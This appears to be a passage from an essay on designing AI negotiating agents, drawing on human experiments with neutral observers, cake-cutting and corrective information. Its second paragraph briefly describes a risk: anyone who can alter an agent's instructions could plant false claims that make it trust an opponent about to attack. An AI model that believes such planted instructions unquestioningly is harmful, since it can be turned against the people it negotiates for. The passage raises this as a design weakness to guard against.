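A designer can also do things that are hard to do with people, such as having a copy of the agent with no stake in a negotiation read the messages and look for shared interests, as the neutral observers did. The copy might still share the agent's other biases. A designer can also keep a correction in an agent's instructions as long as needed, whereas people may forget it or stop believing it. The agent still has to use the correction well, which many of the cake-cutters failed to do.

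The corrections in the political experiments were true, but people usually could not check them, so a false reassurance might have calmed them just as well. An agent that accepts any claim about others in its instructions would have the same weakness. Anyone able to change those instructions could persuade it to trust an opponent that was about to attack.
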